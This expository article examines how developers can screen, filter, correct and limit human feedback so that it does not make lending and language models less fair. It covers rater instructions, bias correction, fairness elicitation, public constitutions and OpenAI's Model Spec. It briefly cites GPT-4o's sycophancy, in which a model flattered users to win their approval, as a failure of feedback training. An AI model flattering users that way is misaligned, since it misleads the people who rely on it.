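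In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that a single default personality couldn't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Giving users more control could help with tone, but it would do less for fairness, because the person rating a response is often not the person it affects. For example, a landlord who asks for help choosing tenants can give a thumbs-up to an answer that favours citizens, but the foreign applicants he turns away never see that answer.

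## Screening feedback and limiting what it can change

Pre-release tests, like the ones that missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, are developers' last chance to check feedback. Before that, developers can choose who gives feedback and what to ask them, filter or correct the answers, and limit what the answers can change during training.

### Telling raters what to judge

A lender that asks a rater whether a refusal was fair may want her to apply the lender's standard or to give her own opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. They argue that developers should openly choose one. Labels collected without a choice neither represent people's views properly nor apply one standard consistently.

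In one study, three randomly assigned groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Each group had different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is low in the first group because one label was much more common than the other, so people would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance.

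The short definition didn't help. A lender that tells raters only to "mark unfair decisions" will probably get judgments based on their personal standards too. A usable instruction would be closer to "mark a refusal unfair if the model accepted someone with the same income, debts and repayment history but a different sex".

High agreement shows that people applied the same rule, but the rule may still be a bad one. Critics can at least challenge a rule that is written down. Röttger and colleagues also warn that no guideline covers every case, and that raters use their own judgement where the guidelines don't apply.

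Developers could find those gaps by having raters record which guideline they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. Suppose two raters disagree about a refusal, and one cites the rule on sex while the other cites the rule on debts. The developers then know they need to say which rule takes priority. If both cite the same rule, its wording may be unclear or one rater may have misapplied it.

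Experts given the same instructions can still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses about mental health. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if they had agreed perfectly, was between 0.09 and 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

The three psychiatrists' ratings differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Some of that could come from one person marking more harshly, which developers could adjust for. But in interviews they also described different priorities, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. Three people are too few to show how common such differences are in the profession, but their ratings and interviews show that the differences can persist despite a rubric.

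### Choosing raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives one of the more detailed accounts of how a company selected raters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and OpenAI compared their answers with its researchers', using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. It also scored the responses candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. For legal reasons, it couldn't hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

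In its instructions for the final evaluation, OpenAI mixed the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. It defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" at length, but for borderline cases it asked raters "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". Raters also put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so OpenAI judged the model by a different standard from the one used to train it.

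OpenAI also hired raters who hadn't taken the screening test and whose answers it didn't use for training. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened raters did, and they agreed with one another slightly more often (77% compared with 73%). Their similar preferences suggest that the model hadn't just learned the tastes of the 40 screened raters. But the new raters came from the same suppliers, so their answers are weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

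Screening raters by their agreement with one another and with experts was still standard in 2024, according to the survey *RLHF Deciphered*. Current practice is hard to assess because most of the major papers on RLHF give no figures for agreement between raters, according to a review cited by Jafari and colleagues.

Screening candidates by how often they agree with the researchers can reject a careful person and accept a careless one. Suppose candidates answer 100 two-choice questions and must match the researchers on 75. One candidate guesses on a third of the questions and matches the researchers on 90% of the rest, so she scores about 77 and passes. Another is careful throughout, but her standard of fairness gives the opposite answer to the researchers' on 30 questions. If she slips 10% of the time, she matches them on 63 of the other 70 questions and on 3 of the 30. She scores 66 and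 fails.

If the developers want people to apply a given standard, failing her may be justified, though they could first check whether she can apply the standard when asked. If they want to know what people think, they have excluded a view before collecting any feedback. A better test for that purpose would use only questions whose answers don't depend on a person's standard, such as which of two applicants has the higher income.

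Developers can also limit how much each person contributes. OpenAI used at most 200 prompts from each user of its earlier models. A similar cap on judgements would stop a few enthusiasts from dominating the feedback, but a coordinated group with many accounts could get around it.

### Removing careless answers without removing dissent

Developers can check the answers they collect for signs of carelessness without having to decide whether an opinion is right. They can include attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer, such as an instruction to select "unfair" whatever the application contains. They can also repeat questions to find people who contradict themselves, and time responses to find people who answer faster than they could read.

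Outlier removal drops raters whose answers are far from everyone else's. If 95 raters think a lender may use nationality and five think it may not, the five will look like outliers on every application where nationality mattered. More data would only make them stand out more.

Whether feedback makes the model less fair depends on the fairness measure, as Taka and colleagues acknowledge, so dropping feedback that does may be less safe than it seems. If raters' feedback had produced the loosened loan model from the earlier example, the three filters below would not all have given the same result for that feedback.

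| Measure used by the filter | Before | After | What happens to the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in precision | 0 points | 30 points | Deleted |
| Average odds difference | 0.075 | 0 | Kept |
| Demographic parity ratio | 0.40 | 0.64 | Kept |

This kind of filter enforces the designers' target. If that is what they want, they should describe it as enforcing a target rather than cleaning data. They also lose the evidence that people object to the target.

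Developers can reduce the danger by setting the removal rules before they see the answers and keeping the removed answers in a separate file. They can then train the model with and without those answers and check whether the removed raters come mostly from one group. If the result changes a lot, as it did when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent raters, someone needs to read the removed answers.

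### Correcting for a rater's leaning

Developers can also keep a rater's answers and adjust for a leaning that they consider irrelevant. For example, raters might prefer responses signed with a woman's name even when the content is no better. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a term for such leanings to direct preference optimisation:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ × (δ(A) − δ(B)))

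Here r is the quality of a response, and δ is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The number θₖ is how strongly rater k favours the attribute, and σ turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. If A and B are equally good but only A has the attribute, a rater with θₖ = 1 picks A 73% of the time. Ordinary training would treat these choices as evidence that A is better, while the corrected version can attribute them to the rater's preference for the attribute.

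The raters' choices alone can't settle how much of their preference for an attribute is bias and how much reflects quality. Suppose three raters have leanings of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the attribute adds nothing to quality. They would make the same choices if their leanings were −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and the attribute added 1 point of quality. Ferrara and colleagues proved that this is true in general. The data can show that one rater favours women's names more than another does, but not whether the average preference is biased or justified.

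By default, a model trained with their method uses the attribute about as often as it did before training. Developers can set a different rate, such as equal use of men's and women's names. The researchers call this choice normative and say the people affected should help make it.

The test used responses signed with names associated with women or men and with Black or White people, and sixty simulated raters with built-in leanings. In the smaller of the two main models, the chance of signing with a woman's name rose from 50% to 96% after ordinary training, but only to about 55% with the correction. Across both models, and for both gender and race, the method removed 81% to 95% of the shift. This was a favourable test, because the simulated raters followed the same formula that the method uses to correct them.

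When the researchers used the method to correct real raters' preference for longer answers, it removed about half of the extra length. It's unclear whether that is the right amount, since a longer answer is sometimes better. They know of no public dataset that identifies its raters and has responses marked by gender or race, so the method's effect on real social biases is still unknown.

The correction covers only attributes that the developers specify, and it suits names and length better than standards of fairness. If some raters prefer answers that point out discrimination, specifying this as an attribute would treat their view as a bias to remove. The method also estimates each person's leaning, and Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating those estimates as personal data.

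### Turning judgements into limits

When Taka and colleagues reversed a label, they trained the model as if that applicant should have had a loan. An alternative is to train the model on repayment records as usual, but use people's judgements to restrict which models are acceptable. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) do this in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* by asking people about pairs of applicants. A person can require that the model treat both alike, require that it treat one at least as well as the other, or leave the pair unrestricted.

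Training then minimises error subject to limits on how far the model violates these judgements. Write h(i) for applicant i's chance of acceptance. For every pair in which people said that j should do at least as well as i,

h(i) − h(j) ≤ γ + αᵢⱼ

and, over all the pairs that the developers asked about,

average of (wᵢⱼ × αᵢⱼ) ≤ η

The developers choose γ, the gap they will tolerate in any pair, and η, the average excess over γ they will tolerate. αᵢⱼ is the excess for a pair, and wᵢⱼ is the share of people who made that judgement. "Treat alike" counts as a judgement in both directions.

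Suppose a model gives Ana an 80% chance of a loan and Ben a 50% chance, and 60% of people say Ben should do at least as well as Ana. If γ is 0.10, the gap of 0.30 exceeds it by 0.20, and weighting this excess by 0.6 gives 0.12. If the developers asked about six pairs and the other five have no excess, the average is 0.02. The model is acceptable if η is 0.03 but not if η is 0.01.

This form limits what feedback can change. A judgement about Ana and Ben doesn't include whether either would repay, so it doesn't add false repayment records to the data. But the model can satisfy the judgement by refusing both, so developers who want to prevent that need a separate limit, such as a cap on how many people the model refuses.

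If some people say that Ana should do at least as well as Ben and others say the reverse, the model can satisfy both judgements by giving Ana and Ben the same chance of a loan. But with enough such conflicts and no tolerance, it would have to give everyone the same chance, which would make it useless for lending.

Jung and colleagues tried the method with 43 students, who each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and said whether the model should treat the two defendants in each pair equally. Their answers produced 1,432 limits, about 33 per student. Some students' judgements barely reduced the model's accuracy, while with others', accuracy fell steadily as fairness increased. The number of limits explained only part of this difference. Among students who set about 16 limits, the model's error rate varied by nearly 8 percentage points.

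When the researchers combined everyone's judgements, about a quarter of them accounted for all the conflict with accuracy, and the most accurate model already satisfied the rest. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that only answers yes or no gives the same answer to at least half of all random pairs. The researchers also measured the results on their training data, and none of the students was subject to COMPAS decisions.

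### Panels of auditors

A lender receives new applications every day, so it can't collect all its fairness judgements in advance. In *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, Bechavod and Roth (2022) study a system that learns in rounds. In each round, a few applicants arrive, the model assigns each a chance of acceptance, and a panel of auditors looks for pairs it treated too differently. An auditor only has to point to one unfair pair, if she sees any, and doesn't have to define similarity.

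The developers set the share of auditors who must object before a pair counts as a violation. Suppose two of five auditors object to a pair. At a 20% threshold, one objection is enough, so the pair counts. At 60% it doesn't, and at 100% all five auditors would have to object. The threshold doesn't change what auditors do, so developers can use one set of objections to compare several thresholds.

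A veto lets a lone auditor act on a problem that the others miss, but it also gives the most power to someone who objects strategically. A panel could also set the tolerated gap itself, using the median of its members' answers to limit the effect of exaggeration.

Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, allows the panel's size, members and voting rule to change from round to round, as long as an extra objection can never cancel a violation. He proved that the number of violations over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the guaranteed limit on the share of rounds with a violation halves each time the number of rounds grows 16-fold. If the lender sees repayment only for people it accepted, halving that limit takes 64 times as many rounds. Both papers are theoretical, and neither includes a test with a panel of real people.

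### Testing an update before release

Even if developers handle feedback carefully, they can't be sure how it changed the model until they measure the effect. They can test each update on held-out data (cases not used for training) and reject it if a fairness measure falls outside a stated range.

Suppose a lender requires a demographic parity ratio of at least 0.80. The figures below are for the pooled models in the second study by Taka and colleagues.

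| Attribute | Current model | Update from marks | Update from marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

If the limit covers only gender, the lender releases the update from marks and rejects the one that also used weights. If it covers all three attributes, both updates fail, but so does the current model. The lender then needs a second rule for attributes already below the limit, such as "no update may lower the ratio further". The update from marks improves the ratio for marital status but still fails on age.

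The number of people in the test matters as much as the limit. Suppose the updated model accepts 250 of 500 men and 208 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.83. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.95, so the true ratio could easily be below 0.80. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women and the same selection rates, the interval would be 0.81 to 0.86.

Testing many updates on the same held-out cases makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so developers need fresh cases from time to time. They should also compare each update with a fixed limit, not only with the previous version. A rule that lets each update lower the ratio by 0.02 would let ten updates lower it by 0.20.

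A parity ratio can't be the only test, because a lender can raise it by refusing more people in the favoured group. Limits on accuracy and total acceptances would expose this, and a test of error rates would catch some problems that the ratio misses. Each extra measure makes it harder for an update to pass, and some combinations of strict limits may be impossible to meet.

If a problem appears after release, developers need a way to return to an earlier version of the model, like the undo option in the second loan study. A lender can provide one by storing each version with a record of the feedback used to produce it.

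Removing one person's earlier feedback is harder, because it means retraining the model without it. Retraining takes little compute for a small loan model but far more for a large language model. Restoring an old model also doesn't reverse decisions based on the bad one, so the lender would have to find the people it refused and review their applications.

### Personal models within shared limits

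Some disagreements don't need a single answer for everyone. Two users of a writing assistant can prefer different tones without affecting anyone else, so each could have a personal model. Developers could let feedback change these models freely within limits that apply to everyone, and run the release tests on every personal model. Taka and colleagues leave open how best to combine personal models with a shared one.

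One approach is to mix the shared model with a personal one. Suppose a shared hiring model selects 50% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.90, and one manager's personal model selects 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.60. If a random third of her candidates go to the personal model and the rest go to the shared one, women's selection rate is 40% and the ratio is 0.80. Sending a larger share to the personal model would push the ratio below the 0.80 limit. Like other rules that rely on chance, mixing is easier to defend for matters such as tone than for decisions about people.

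Personal models that each pass the test can still fail it when taken together. For example, two loan officers might each have a model with a ratio of 0.90.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First officer accepts | 720 of 900 (80%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| Second officer accepts | 40 of 100 (40%) | 324 of 900 (36%) |
| Both together | 760 of 1,000 (76%) | 396 of 1,000 (39.6%) |

The combined ratio is 0.52, because most women go to the stricter officer. A lender therefore has to test its combined decisions as well as each model.

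### The law as an outer limit

The law restricts what feedback may change, whatever raters and designers agree on. The four-fifths rule comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection, issued in 1978. It doesn't govern loans, so a lender that adopts its 0.80 threshold is using it for convenience. An employer that meets the rule isn't automatically safe, since the guidelines allow smaller differences to count as adverse impact.

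On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, which covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a group without adequate justification. Workers can still sue employers over disparate impact because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Some states also have their own rules.

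The law on lending is less settled, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact and lenders have relied on the regulations that implement it. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from those regulations, so a lender needs to check which version is in force.

The order leaves the ban on intentional discrimination in place. A lender that fails its own parity test can't lower the cut-off for women, because the same act prohibits treating applicants differently based on sex or marital status.

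The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum parity ratio. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many used in hiring, and places several duties on their providers that bear directly on feedback:

- They must examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them.
- If a system keeps learning after release, they must limit the risk that its biased outputs influence its later inputs.
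- They must protect the system against deliberate corruption of its training data.
- They must have the system assessed again after a substantial modification, unless they planned the change and documented it in the original assessment.

The last duty gives providers a reason to state in advance how much a model may change in response to feedback. Taka and colleagues suggest that feedback from affected people could also contribute to the regular assessments the Act requires.

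The Act came into force in August 2024, and its high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, so providers should check which date applies to them. A delay wouldn't suspend the EU's discrimination laws, which already apply to decisions made with AI.

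## Agreeing on a fairness standard before training

The law rules out some fairness standards but leaves a lender many to choose from. If the lender chooses one before collecting feedback, it can check each rater's judgement against that standard. Suppose the standard is that changing an applicant's sex must never change the decision, and a rater marks the model's rejection of a woman's application as unfair. The lender can resubmit the application with only the sex changed. If the model approves it, the rater has found a breach and the lender should correct the model. If the model still rejects it, the rater may have made a mistake or may disagree with the standard. The lender should refer any disagreement with the standard to whoever can revise it, rather than add it to the training data.

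Choosing a standard early also stops the lender from picking whichever measure makes the finished model look best. But people have to commit before they have seen the standard applied to many real cases, and some change their minds once they have. The attempts so far differ mainly in who chooses the standard.

### Negotiating over measures

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, tested a process for people with no AI training who could be affected by credit decisions. They recruited 18 people aged 18 to 47, who each attended two one-hour sessions about a model that rates applicants' credit as good or bad. The process has four steps:

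1. **Explain.** Working individually, each person explored eight fairness measures on a screen, with plain definitions and charts. They could open the applications behind a figure, or change a label and watch the measures move.
2. **Ask.** Each person ranked their three favourite measures, set a tolerance and gave reasons.
3. **Review.** In teams of six, people went through the definitions again, so that they would be arguing about the same things.
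4. **Negotiate.** The team had to agree unanimously on a measure, which could be a new one. The researchers stayed out of the discussion.

The researchers put people with similar rankings in different teams, so that every team would have something to disagree about. One person missed the team session.

Nobody put equal selection rates first, although Luo and colleagues describe this as the most widely used measure in research on AI fairness. Seven people put conditional statistical parity first, which compares selection rates only among people who match on a relevant fact, such as their type of job. Six chose counterfactual fairness, and five chose consistency, which checks whether the model treats an applicant like the five most similar applicants. Two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equal first. The largest gap between groups that people would accept ranged from 0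 to 30 percentage points.

All three teams reached an agreement. The points in the table come from people's private rankings, with 3 for a first choice, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. They exclude the person who missed the team session.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for conditional statistical parity | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| Points for counterfactual fairness | 8 | 7 | 6 |
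| Points for consistency | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| How the team decided | Majority votes, then discussion | Failed votes, then compromise | A debate led by two people |
| Measure to apply first | Conditional statistical parity | Conditional statistical parity | Counterfactual fairness |
| Measure to apply next | Counterfactual fairness | Counterfactual fairness and consistency | Conditional statistical parity |

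In Team 2, everyone explained their choices, but nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. The team broke the deadlock by combining measures.

Team 3's choice is harder to interpret. It prioritized the measure with the fewest points of the three. One member who supported counterfactual fairness in the debate had left it out of their private top three. Luo and colleagues observed that a few members dominated this team's discussion, with one person leading each side. The others may have found the winning argument convincing or gone along with a confident speaker. Collecting private rankings again after the debate would have helped distinguish these explanations.

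Combining measures also leaves some of the disagreement unresolved. Suppose that among applicants with management jobs, the model accepts 60% of men and 45% of women because the men have more savings. The lender could close the gap by using a lower cut-off for women. But then the model would accept some women whom it would refuse if their sex were changed to male, which violates counterfactual fairness as the researchers measured it. Team 1 wanted to apply conditional statistical parity first and use counterfactual fairness for a second look when someone complained, but that doesn't establish which measure should take priority when they conflict.

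Which facts people are matched on matters just as much. One participant objected that age affects credit history and employment, so matching people on those facts could hide unfairness. Suppose 80 of 100 older applicants have a long credit history but only 20 of 100 younger ones do, and the model accepts 75% of people with a long history and 25% of the rest, whatever their age. There is no age gap among people with similar histories, but overall the model accepts 65% of older applicants and 35% of younger ones, a younger-to-older ratio of 0.54.

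None of the agreements that Luo and colleagues report includes a tolerance or a list of matching facts, so a lender couldn't yet test a model against them. No one trained a model to meet them either. The study shows that small groups of lay people can agree in about an hour on which measures to use, even when researchers deliberately put people who disagree in the same group.

### Letting models vote

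An earlier project, WeBuildAI (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), didn't require participants to agree. It concerned a charity in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food and decides which organisation gets each donation. Choosing a nearby recipient saves volunteers' time, but one further away may serve people in greater need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff weigh distance and need differently.

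Each participant built models of their priorities by choosing between pairs of possible recipients or by writing scoring rules, then picked the model that represented them best. When a donation came in, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings into a short list for staff to choose from. Participants were confident that their models reflected their beliefs, and the researchers reported that the combined algorithm improved the distribution of donations.

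A quiet volunteer's model votes as reliably as a talkative one's, so this design avoids the problem in Team 3. But somebody still has to decide which facts the models may use and how much each group's votes count. The participants helped decide that too, and gave the most weight to the charity's staff.

WeBuildAI fixes a procedure in advance but never states a fairness standard. If a recipient complains that it was passed over unfairly, the charity can show the vote count, but it has no written rule to check the complaint against. That may be acceptable for distributing donated food, but a lender has to give more of an explanation than a vote count.

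### A constitution written by the public

Developers can use a written standard directly to train a language model. In Constitutional AI, a method the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles called a constitution. The model criticises and rewrites its own responses using these principles. An AI system then compares pairs of responses by the same principles, in place of human raters.

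Anthropic's staff had chosen the principles themselves. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 US adults to help write an alternative set. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Users can't reply to one another, so nobody can dominate a debate. The participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

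The organisers removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, repetitive, irrelevant or technically unworkable. Most of these removals are routine, but a moderator who calls a proposal irrelevant or unworkable also stops everyone else from voting on it.

Polis sorts voters into opinion groups by how they vote, and here it found two. To favour statements with support in both, the organisers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' agreement rates. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 82% support overall but a score of 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.29. A statement that 75% of each group supports scores 0.56 and ranks higher. The Community Notes algorithm follows the same principle.

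The organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The public constitution left out statements that divided the two groups, including one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Many disputes about fairness come down to choices like these, which the constitution doesn't settle.

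The researchers trained one model on each constitution and tested both on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. A typical question describes two people and asks which of them did something, without giving any evidence. A biased model names the person who fits the stereotype instead of answering that there isn't enough information. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, disability, nationality and race. The two models scored about the same on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness.

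So public input didn't make the model worse on these tests. But public authorship may not have caused the reduction in bias, because the constitutions differed in content and wording, and Anthropic's staff could have written the same extra principles about accessibility. BBQ also measures stereotyped answers, not whether people with disabilities, for example, think the new model treats them fairly.

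### What OpenAI did with public input

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, to judge responses instead of principles. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the ideal behaviour, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the company's published Model Spec.

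On average, people agreed with that model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, honesty and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of responses, random ranking would score 50%. But if people split 80 to 20 on every pair, a Spec that matched the majority each time would also score 80%, and no Spec could do better. The figure could mean that most people share OpenAI's standard on most questions, or that a fifth of people disagree with it on every question. OpenAI also warns that the reasoning model had already been trained on human preference data. Some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the text of the Spec.

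The company had a researcher read participants' rankings and reasons and propose new wording. It also had a reasoning model propose changes and keep those that brought the resulting rankings closer to the participants'. The automated method missed some things the researcher noticed, such as people wanting the AI to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. It could handle far more participants, but it favours the majority because it selects changes by how well they match the crowd's rankings.

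OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It changed its guidance on political content, as LLMBase reported in *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI declined to let its models produce political material tailored to a particular audience because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. It also held back a proposal to allow erotica for adults, saying this needed more research and product work.

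These were reasonable grounds for caution, since participants had judged one prompt at a time and had no reason to consider what millions of similar requests could do. But OpenAI didn't check with the participants that its proposals matched what they had meant. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules, so the public could most easily influence the parts of the Spec with the lowest stakes.

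### The Model Spec of October 2026

The current version of the Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, is a standard set by a developer, OpenAI, which reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

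According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This order leaves out people affected by a user's request. For example, rental applicants can't instruct the model that a landlord is using to help choose tenants. They depend on OpenAI's limits and on how the model applies values such as care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

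Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck, and that it admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. OpenAI's employees can influence the Spec more directly. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), published that March, explains that any employee can propose a change and that a group from several departments approves the final text.

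The same document describes tests that check whether models follow the Spec. These tests could reveal a shift if feedback from raters pulled a model away from it. OpenAI says it treats training that teaches behaviour inconsistent with the Spec as a serious bug, and responds by adjusting either the behaviour or the Spec. Revising a bad rule is sensible, but a developer can also resolve a mismatch by rewriting its standard to fit what the model already does. Publishing each version at least lets other people see when this happens.

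### The case for the designers

Courts and regulators hold a lender, not a panel of applicants, responsible for the lender's decisions, and the panel may have disbanded long before the losses or complaints arrive. If the panel could impose a standard that the lender thought reckless or illegal, the lender would be responsible for a choice it hadn't made.

Designers can also see how choices interact. Participants in OpenAI's survey looked at single conversations, while the company's reviewers had to consider safety policy, mass persuasion and whether the model could reliably tell what a user intended. In lending, an applicant may reasonably want a lower cut-off without knowing how it would affect defaults among other borrowers.

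A standard that outsiders can't easily change also protects people against whoever is loudest or best organised. If users could have changed the Model Spec by giving enough thumbs-up ratings, OpenAI would have had no grounds for calling GPT-4o's sycophancy a failure.

All of this works only if someone can hold the designers to account. Regulators can do that when a lender breaks the law, but they have much less influence over which of several lawful standards it picks.

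### The case for the people affected

When designers choose a target, they take one side in a dispute about what is fair. If a lender chooses equal precision to limit its losses, that choice harms applicants who would have repaid but were refused. The credit study suggests how much experts and applicants can disagree, since nobody's first choice was the measure researchers use most. If designers call their own choice "the intended outcome" and everyone else's "noise", they dismiss the other views without giving a reason.

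Affected people also know things that designers don't. Nakao and colleagues argue that relying only on machine-learning experts ignores what ordinary users can contribute, and that numerical measures miss part of what people mean by fairness. Someone refused credit because she recently moved to a new country may see why length of credit history is a poor basis for comparing applicants.

Consulting such people without giving them any power may change very little, because designers can accept the suggestions they already agree with and decline the rest. In "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", a 1969 article about city planning, Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as a form of tokenism if the people in charge keep the sole right to decide. OpenAI's survey is open to that criticism, although the company published its data and reasons, so others can argue with the result.

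A right to change the fairness standard need not let anyone change it immediately or without others' agreement. The case of the people affected is strongest when several lawful and workable standards remain and the designers prefer one mainly because it suits them.

### Testing both claims

Dominant speakers can sway a company's staff as well as a lay panel like Team 3, since staff may be influenced by seniority and job security in addition to eloquence. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach real consensus when they write trade-offs down precisely, but outsiders can't tell whether any of that consensus is deference. Luo and colleagues recorded private rankings, which make Team 3's shift visible. Private votes before and after a discussion would help either kind of group, so the risk of dominance is a reason to choose a better procedure rather than to favour the authority of staff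 or lay panels.

Unrepresentative samples are a bigger problem for the view that affected people should set the standard. Luo and colleagues recruited through public and university social media, and their participants were 28 years old on average. Everyone in OpenAI's survey had to read English, and only Americans contributed to the public constitution. Designers can allow for such a group's leanings if it only advises them, but if the group decides, its leanings become the standard. However, the staff of one company are hardly a better sample.

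A panel that represents the public may still not represent the people a decision affects. If foreign nationals make up 5% of a population, a representative panel of 1,000 includes 50 of them. Suppose 90% of them support a rule against using nationality, and 40% of everyone else does. The rule gets 42.5% support and fails. Rewarding agreement between opinion groups might not change that result, because those 50 people might not form a group of their own. For a lending standard, it would make more sense to draw the panel mainly from applicants, including people the lender refused.

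When principles are vague, the people who write them may not end up deciding the cases, which weakens both sides' claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values often conflict, though few people would object to them. He adds that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. The landlord's request is a hard case because faithfulness favours giving him the ranking he wants, while care favours the applicants. If he asks the model to prefer tenants with a long local rental history, which is lawful in many places but disadvantages recent immigrants, the five values alone don't settle what it should do. The decision then passes to the model and the people who write its training examples and tests.

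A constitution written by the public has the same weakness. People who disagree about immigration can all vote for "balanced" answers, but they will still disagree about whether a particular answer is balanced.

OpenAI recognised the danger in March, when it wrote that the Spec should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". It also proposed a useful test, which is that two readers should usually agree on whether a response is inside or outside the rules. A lender could run that test before training by giving its draft standard and 50 applications to several people who didn't help write the standard. If they classify the decisions differently, the standard isn't finished. The lender can send the cases they disagree on back to the panel and use its rulings as worked examples.

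This suggests dividing the authority between the lender and a panel drawn mainly from applicants. The lender would publish the limits it can't change, such as its legal duties and the losses it can survive, along with the evidence for them. The panel would then choose among the standards that fit within those limits. The lender could reject the panel's choice, but it would have to give its reasons publicly and let the panel respond. WeBuildAI came closest to this arrangement, since participants' models produced the short list and staff made the final choice. Nobody in these projects tried using it to set a fairness standard that a model then had to meet.

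The lender would also have to say in advance when it will reconsider the standard. It could reconvene the panel every year, and sooner if objections pass a stated share of all marks. A coordinated group could reach that share on purpose, so passing it should trigger a new discussion and not an automatic change. Until the panel has met, raters would keep applying the old standard, and the lender would keep their objections in a separate file for the panel to read.
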